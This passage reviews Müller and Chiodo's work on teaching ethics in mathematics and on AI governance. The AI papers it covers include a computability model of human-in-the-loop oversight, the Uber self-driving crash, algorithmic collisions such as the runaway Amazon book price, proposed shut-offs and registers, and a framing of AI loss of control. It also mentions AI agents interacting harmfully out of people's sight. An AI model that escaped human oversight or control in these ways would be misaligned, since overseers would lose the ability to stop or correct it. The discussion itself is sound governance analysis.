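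Kossak called their picture of the typical mathematician, as someone who avoids publicity and is uncomfortable in committees, "cartoonish and false". He remembered the mathematicians of Warsaw in the 1970s and 80s, many of whom opposed the communist government. Janusz Onyszkiewicz, who taught him model theory, became the spokesman of the Solidarity trade union and later served twice as defence minister.

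These are impressive people, but Kossak's evidence also comes from personal acquaintance, in a department that was a centre of dissent. Most of his stories are about political courage, which someone can have without considering the effects of their own mathematics. His closest example to professional ethics is a 1971 conference that logicians organised in Denmark to protest against NATO funding for another meeting.

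Müller had already made a milder version of this objection. In 2022 he complained that hardly any data existed on what research mathematicians think about ethics. In the later survey he wrote that the levels came largely from what Chiodo and Bursill-Hall had observed in mathematics departments, and warned against "folk narratives" that scholars repeat without checking. He cited recent surveys suggesting that many mathematicians want to do better but don't always know how. Those findings fit neither the caricature nor Kossak's view that general ethics is enough.

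Kossak also argued that nobody learns to act ethically by taking a course. He gave the example of the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who joined the Nazi party despite his learning. Kossak thought people learn this from role models instead.

The course's stated aims are mostly more modest than this. According to Chiodo's notes, the course is meant to show students where ethical problems arise, without solving them or dictating what is right. He compares it to teaching doctors the trapezoidal rule, an elementary way to estimate the area under a curve, which is useful to them though far from the frontier of mathematics. But according to the notes' abstract, students will also learn "how to change their actions", and Müller wrote in 2022 that they were supposed to improve in both awareness and action. Kossak's objection does apply to that stronger claim.

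The two sides agree more about role models than they seem to. In *Teaching Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo and Bursill-Hall (2019) asked for a lecture series, exercises in other courses and a supportive environment where students can see that the teaching has value. A lecturer who takes the ethical part of a problem sheet seriously is the kind of role model Kossak has in mind.

There is little evidence on students. In the first lecture, Chiodo asks students what ethics in mathematics means, once before and once after two problems. Early answers include "Nothing" and "Mathematics can't hurt anyone". About twenty minutes later, they talk about responsibility, restraint and consulting the people affected. This suggests they quickly learn what the subject is about, though they chose to attend and could guess what the lecturer hoped to hear.

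Yasmine and Siewert, who took part in 2023–24, described a longer effect in *Our Experience and Learnings from the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Course*. They spent more than 15 hours with other students applying the ten pillars to an imaginary AI bus timetable for Canterbury. Under the first pillar, they asked whether the city needed a new timetable at all, which the mathematicians found very unfamiliar. Under the second, they realised that none of them had ever driven a bus. Their account is favourable, but they were volunteers, and Zoya Yasmine later suggested changes to Chiodo's notes on law.

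Larger classes would give a better test, because not all of their students have sought out ethics. Shah leads a project on embedded exercises at Queen Mary University of London, whose *Embedding ethics and sustainability in mathematics courses* lists Müller and Chiodo among the co-investigators. Shah's slides for a talk, *Teaching Ethics in Mathematics*, report a first trial in two applied mathematics modules with 300 to 400 students each. Another set of Shah's slides, *Teaching Ethics and Sustainability in Mathematics*, includes an anonymous survey that asks students whether they had heard of ethics in mathematics before and what they found most interesting about the exercises. The answers could show whether ordinary students notice and care about the ethical questions, but not whether they would refuse an unethical project at work.

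## Papers on human oversight, interacting algorithms and AI regulation

Müller co-wrote each of the following papers on AI with Chiodo. The most technical is about human-in-the-loop systems, in which a person takes part in an automated decision or can stop it. The term covers both a clerk who can only click "accept" and a doctor who questions a diagnostic program at every step, although companies and lawmakers often present the person in the loop as a safeguard.

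In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) used ideas from mathematical logic to draw the distinction. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Chiodo led the work and John Burden of Cambridge oversaw it. Müller, Paul Siewert, Jean-Luc Wetherall and Zoya Yasmine contributed equally. Siewert and Yasmine had earlier taken the Cambridge ethics course.

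### The person as an oracle

An oracle machine is a standard idea in computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and can't work out. It is an ordinary step-by-step program that can also pause at certain points, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer, without access to how the oracle reached it.

Chiodo and colleagues treated the software as the program and the person as the oracle. They did not assume that people are wise or consistent. A developer can't predict the person's answer, and can only decide when to ask and what to do with the reply. The person can also reply with an emergency stop, which halts the program without a result.

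The classification depends on how many "real queries" the program makes. A query is real if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. The authors described three arrangements, using a route planner as their example:

- **Trivial monitoring** has no real queries. The driver enters a start and a destination, and the planner offers one route, which the driver can take or refuse.
- **Endpoint action** has one real query, at the very end. The planner offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one.
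- **Involved interaction** has more than one real query, and possibly no fixed limit. The driver types "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner asks when, what the driver needs to bring and who else is coming. Later questions depend on earlier answers. The planner might end up suggesting the train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

Logicians call the second pattern a many-one reduction and the third a Turing reduction. A Turing reduction can solve more problems with the same oracle, so the authors concluded that a given person can contribute most through involved interaction. Each question to the person also shows part of what the program is doing, which breaks one large black box into several smaller ones.

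The route planner example also shows a limit of the theory. If the planner asks twenty yes-or-no questions, the answers can combine in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways. The planner could instead work out a route for every combination and let the driver choose from the full list at the end. The two designs are nearly equivalent in the theory, but a driver could answer the questions in a minute and would find the list unusable. Chiodo and colleagues pointed this out, noting that people don't operate like abstract oracles. Much of the practical case for involved interaction therefore comes from human psychology, which the formal model leaves out.

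Real queries are also hard for a regulator to count. In one of the paper's examples, a program has to guess a number n = m + k, where m and k are unknown whole numbers. If it asks whether m is even, every value of n is still possible, so the query isn't real. If it then asks whether k is even, the two answers together show whether n is even, so the second query is real, even though it would be useless without the first. A regulator therefore has to study the whole program to judge any one query. A company could also ask impressive questions and then ignore the answers.

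### Five kinds of failure and the Uber crash

The authors sorted the failures of these systems into five kinds. They developed the list from one author's ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, which they then compared with the research literature. The start-ups' developers understood how their software could break but often dismissed all other failures as "human error".

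The paper's main case is the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car, in March 2018. Uber was testing the car with an employee at the wheel, whose role was trivial monitoring because they could take over but could not otherwise influence the software.

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software had no category for someone crossing the road away from a crossing, and spent 4.1 seconds switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". It predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left but warned the driver with only 0.2 seconds left, which is about human reaction time. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. All five kinds of failure occurred:

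1. **The machine:** the software did not recognise a pedestrian.
2. **The process:** the driver had to hover over the controls without touching them, had been given nothing to do for 19 minutes, and got the warning too late.
3. **The interface between person and machine:** the set-up made it possible to watch a video while supervising the car.
4. **The person:** the driver was not paying attention.
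5. **Outside circumstances:** Uber had a poor safety culture and, by the authors' account, the law put criminal and civil liability on the driver and none on the company.

The case is a good argument against blaming only the driver, but a weaker one for asking people more questions, because 5.6 seconds is too short for a driver and a car to have a conversation. A single early alert that something unidentified was in the road would probably have been more useful.

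The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, which the authors classed as a failure of endpoint action, is another case in which one better message could have changed the outcome. The alarm system alerted an employee on his third day in the job to a fire but did not give its exact location. A guard climbed to the wrong attic, and the fire brigade got the call more than 30 minutes after the first alarm.

More questions can even make oversight worse. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a human approve every decision is the strongest but slowest form of control, and it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. That is a reason to reserve it for cases involving high stakes or vulnerable people. Chiodo and colleagues accepted that long interactions cause fatigue but still generally preferred them.

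### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, generally forbids solely automated decisions that have legal or similar effects on someone, unless the person consents or another exception applies. Chiodo and colleagues read this ban as covering trivial monitoring, in which a human can only stop the process and so has no meaningful influence on its result. They think endpoint action is currently enough to take a decision outside the article.

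They relied mainly on a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The EU's Court of Justice found that banks relied so heavily on SCHUFA's scores that the company itself was making automated decisions, even though the banks decided who got a loan and there appeared to be a person in the loop. In the paper's terms, endpoint action had reverted to trivial monitoring. The authors argued that SCHUFA could have avoided this by asking the bank real questions during the scoring, such as whether an applicant's postcode was relevant. That might have helped, but the authors conceded that a bank could give the same answer for every applicant, which would make its answers just another automatic rule.

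Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises this duty as enabling people to watch for anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its outputs, and override or disregard them. Chiodo and colleagues argued that someone who sees only a finished score often can't oversee a system this way, because they can't tell whether the score depends on factors such as religion or race.

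They therefore wanted regulators to recommend involved interaction in their guidance, which goes beyond what Article 14 requires. Most of the abilities Article 14 lists concern an output that already exists, so a reviewer at the end of the process could have them, given a good explanation and enough time to read it.

### Explaining a decision and taking responsibility for it

The authors also claimed that there is an "unavoidable" trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. More questions reveal more of the process, but they also mix the person's contribution with the machine's. After an accident, it is therefore harder to tell which contribution caused the harm than it is with endpoint action, where one person makes one choice.

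They argued for this without proving it as a theorem, and they gave no measure of explainability or responsibility. Part of the argument is right. Suppose a loan program asks a clerk ten questions and then makes a bad decision. An investigator with a full log could change the clerk's third answer and run the program again. But the program might then ask a different fourth question, which the clerk never answered, and the investigator would have to guess from there.

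"Unavoidable" is too strong, though, because if the later questions stay the same, the second run clearly shows the effect of the third answer. A simple arrangement doesn't guarantee clear responsibility either. The Uber driver worked under the simplest one, and the authors still found failures of all five kinds.

Courts can also assign responsibility without knowing the exact cause, as another of the paper's examples shows. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a deadly disease, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose fibres had caused it, so British courts held liable every employer who had materially increased the risk. An employer responsible for 30% of the exposure time might owe 30% of the damages.

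Chiodo and colleagues suggested this as a model for human-machine failures, to stop companies from using workers as scapegoats. It would need some substitute for exposure time, and courts would have no obvious way to decide how much of the damages to attribute to a confusing screen or a rushed training course. But if courts adopted such a rule, a system could ask many questions and still leave it fairly clear who pays. The trade-off would then apply much less to legal responsibility than to tracing causes.

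### When algorithms meet

Human oversight is even harder when a problem arises between two systems and no one monitors both. In an early concept paper, *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, Chiodo and Müller (2025) used the term "algorithmic collision" for harm that arises when separately built algorithms interact in ways their makers did not foresee.

Their clearest example is from 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon were selling *The Making of a Fly*. By Chiodo and Müller's figures, one seller's algorithm set its price each day at 0.9963 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's algorithm charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price, possibly because that seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if an order came in. Each daily cycle therefore multiplied the price by

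0.9963 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.266.

At that rate, the price of a $20 book would pass $23 million in about two months. The actual price reached $23,698,655.93 before one of the sellers noticed and switched off the algorithm.

Neither rule is absurd by itself, but the price kept rising because the product of the two numbers is greater than 1. If the second seller had added less than about 0.37%, the price would have drifted downwards. Either seller could also have stopped the loop by setting a maximum price. If the algorithms had repriced ten times a second, the book would have gone from $20 to over $2 million in about five seconds, too fast for a person to step in.

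Some of the paper's examples fit less well. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because a technician forgot to copy over some code and its system kept repeating orders. That was mostly a fault inside one company. In a better, though hypothetical, example, several electricity companies each choose 2 a.m. as the quietest time to switch on their customers' devices, causing a surge that none of them expected.

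Chiodo and Müller then counted the possible interactions. N systems form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so 20 systems form 190. For large N, halving the number of systems leaves about a quarter of the pairs. If regulators deal with 70% of the systems, both systems remain uncontrolled in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the pairs. Chiodo and Müller therefore state that dealing with 70% of systems deals with 91% of collisions.

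This calculation assumes that controlling one system makes all of its interactions safe. That was true of the booksellers, but a safe self-driving car can still be hit by an unsafe one. If both systems have to be safe, the figure falls from 91% to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

The calculation also assumes that every pair of algorithms is equally likely to interact and equally dangerous, although most algorithms never interact, and that harm comes from pairs. In the electricity example, harm comes from the total load. If 70% of equally large companies staggered their switching, the remaining surge would be 30% of the original, rather than the 9% that counting pairs gives. Chiodo and Müller acknowledged that not all interactions add the same risk. The 91% figure is best read as illustrating that partial measures can achieve a lot.

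Chiodo and Müller expected the problem to grow with AI agents, which carry out whole tasks for people, such as finding and booking a flight. They treated interactions between agents as a special case of algorithmic collision, and thought that agents would almost certainly collide where people can't see it. They considered it reasonable to estimate that the number of uncontrolled systems would rise fiftyfold in five years, which would increase the number of interactions about 2,500 times. Agents may also do harm because their users' interests conflict, even if the agents know about each other. Better information about which systems are operating would not solve that problem.

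### Registers, licences and automatic shut-offs

Chiodo and Müller proposed three remedies and expected none to be enough alone. The first is a register of important systems that records who controls them, where they operate and how they behave. To protect trade secrets and small companies, it could cover only the riskiest systems, or begin with those that governments use, though the two booksellers' systems would almost certainly not have been on it.

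The second is a licence for companies, their directors or individual developers. Applicants would have to pass a test on safe development, and a regulator could revoke the licence after serious harm, as dangerous drivers lose theirs. Unlike the complaints procedure in the oath paper, the licence would also apply to people outside the professional societies.

Chiodo and Müller saw no strong reason to limit licences to high-risk fields, partly because they expected the cost to be fairly low, though they gave no estimate. They wrote that regulators would have to set a threshold. If it were low, a bookseller who types a pricing formula into a website might need a licence, but a high threshold would exempt such booksellers.

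The third remedy is an automatic shut-off that trips when a system suddenly speeds up or changes its behaviour, like the safety switch in a house's electrical supply. It would have stopped the booksellers' loop. For Knight Capital, the authors imagined a limit of $1 million in trades per minute, when the firm traded roughly $29 million per minute during the failure. But the limit has to be above the firm's normal trading rate, which they didn't give. Shutting down can also be dangerous, for example if a car stops dead on a motorway.

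### Regulating AI by its effects

An earlier proposal, *Regulating AI*, first posted in 2024, dealt with AI systems one at a time. It classified them by whether their impact is big or small and whether the team behind them is big or small. The two don't always match, since a handful of people can release a system that affects millions. Müller wrote the paper with Chiodo and the legal scholars Henning Grosse Ruse-Khan, Lea Ossmann-Magiera and Herbert Zech.

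For Small AI, the authors thought direct regulation was unlikely to work and often unnecessary. They proposed forms of strict liability, under which the operator pays for harm even if nobody was careless. This gives operators a reason to prevent harm, provided they have enough money or insurance to pay for it.

They proposed constant monitoring for Big AI, in which people would test random samples of a system's behaviour and its operator would receive penalty points for problems. Sampling suits their aim of catching systematic harm, but it would miss many rare disasters. A sample of 1,000 decisions will almost certainly include a harmful one if 1 in 100 is harmful, but the chance is only about 10% if 1 in 10,000 is. In the collisions paper, Chiodo and Müller added that such sampling is necessary but can't by itself contain a problem that escalates faster than people can respond.

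### Fitting AI into decisions about war

Müller was among the researchers on a 2022–2025 project about governments' use of AI to help decide whether to go to war, according to Australian National University's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025). He was also first author of *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025), a paper on the people who fit AI into military and government organisations. He and his co-authors posted a first version in January 2025, and a journal published it a year later.

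In *Integrators at war* (2026), Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht used the term "integrators" for people who work between AI developers, who may know little about politics, and users, who may know little about AI. Integrators include project managers, lawyers and interface experts. The paper argued that research and public debate often overlook them.

Müller and colleagues used the example of the Signal group chat in which senior American officials discussed an impending attack in Yemen. The encryption worked perfectly, but a journalist was added to the chat because an official's phone had stored the journalist's number under the wrong name. Müller and colleagues had no doubt that well-trained integrators would have noticed the risk in advance.

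Perhaps they would have, but the officials could also have ignored them. The authors similarly argued that a politician can overrule an integrator or dismiss an outside consultant, which discourages people from raising problems. They wanted integrators involved before anyone builds the system, and adapted the ten pillars into a guide for the integrators' work.

Decisions about going to war are particularly hard for AI because there are few past cases to learn from and each new enemy is different. Nobody can check afterwards what would have happened if a government had decided otherwise. This is a strong argument for caution, but it also makes the authors' remedy hard to test, because a government that followed all ten pillars might never find out whether its decisions had improved.

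### What it means to be in control

Müller's most recent paper on AI, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), is about what people would lose if they lost control. It defines control as the ability to choose realistic goals that are not certain to come about anyway, and then to reach them reliably. Müller was the third of four authors.

On this account, control requires that people can set and change goals, that they have a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and that they have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The goals of the system's different parts must also fit together well enough. The booksellers, for example, presumably wanted to sell a book at a profit, but for weeks neither of them noticed that the price had become ridiculous. They had lost some control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues emphasised that this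 can happen, and concluded that AI far below superintelligence can already cause people to lose control.

The definition helps find the point at which a system fails, but it is very broad, like the definition of politics in the artefacts paper. People who warn about losing control of AI usually mean systems that humans can no longer stop or correct. The authors did not reject that concern. They said that control comes in levels, so losing it over something minor need not mean losing it over anything important. For example, a bookseller who discovers a runaway pricing algorithm can still switch it off.
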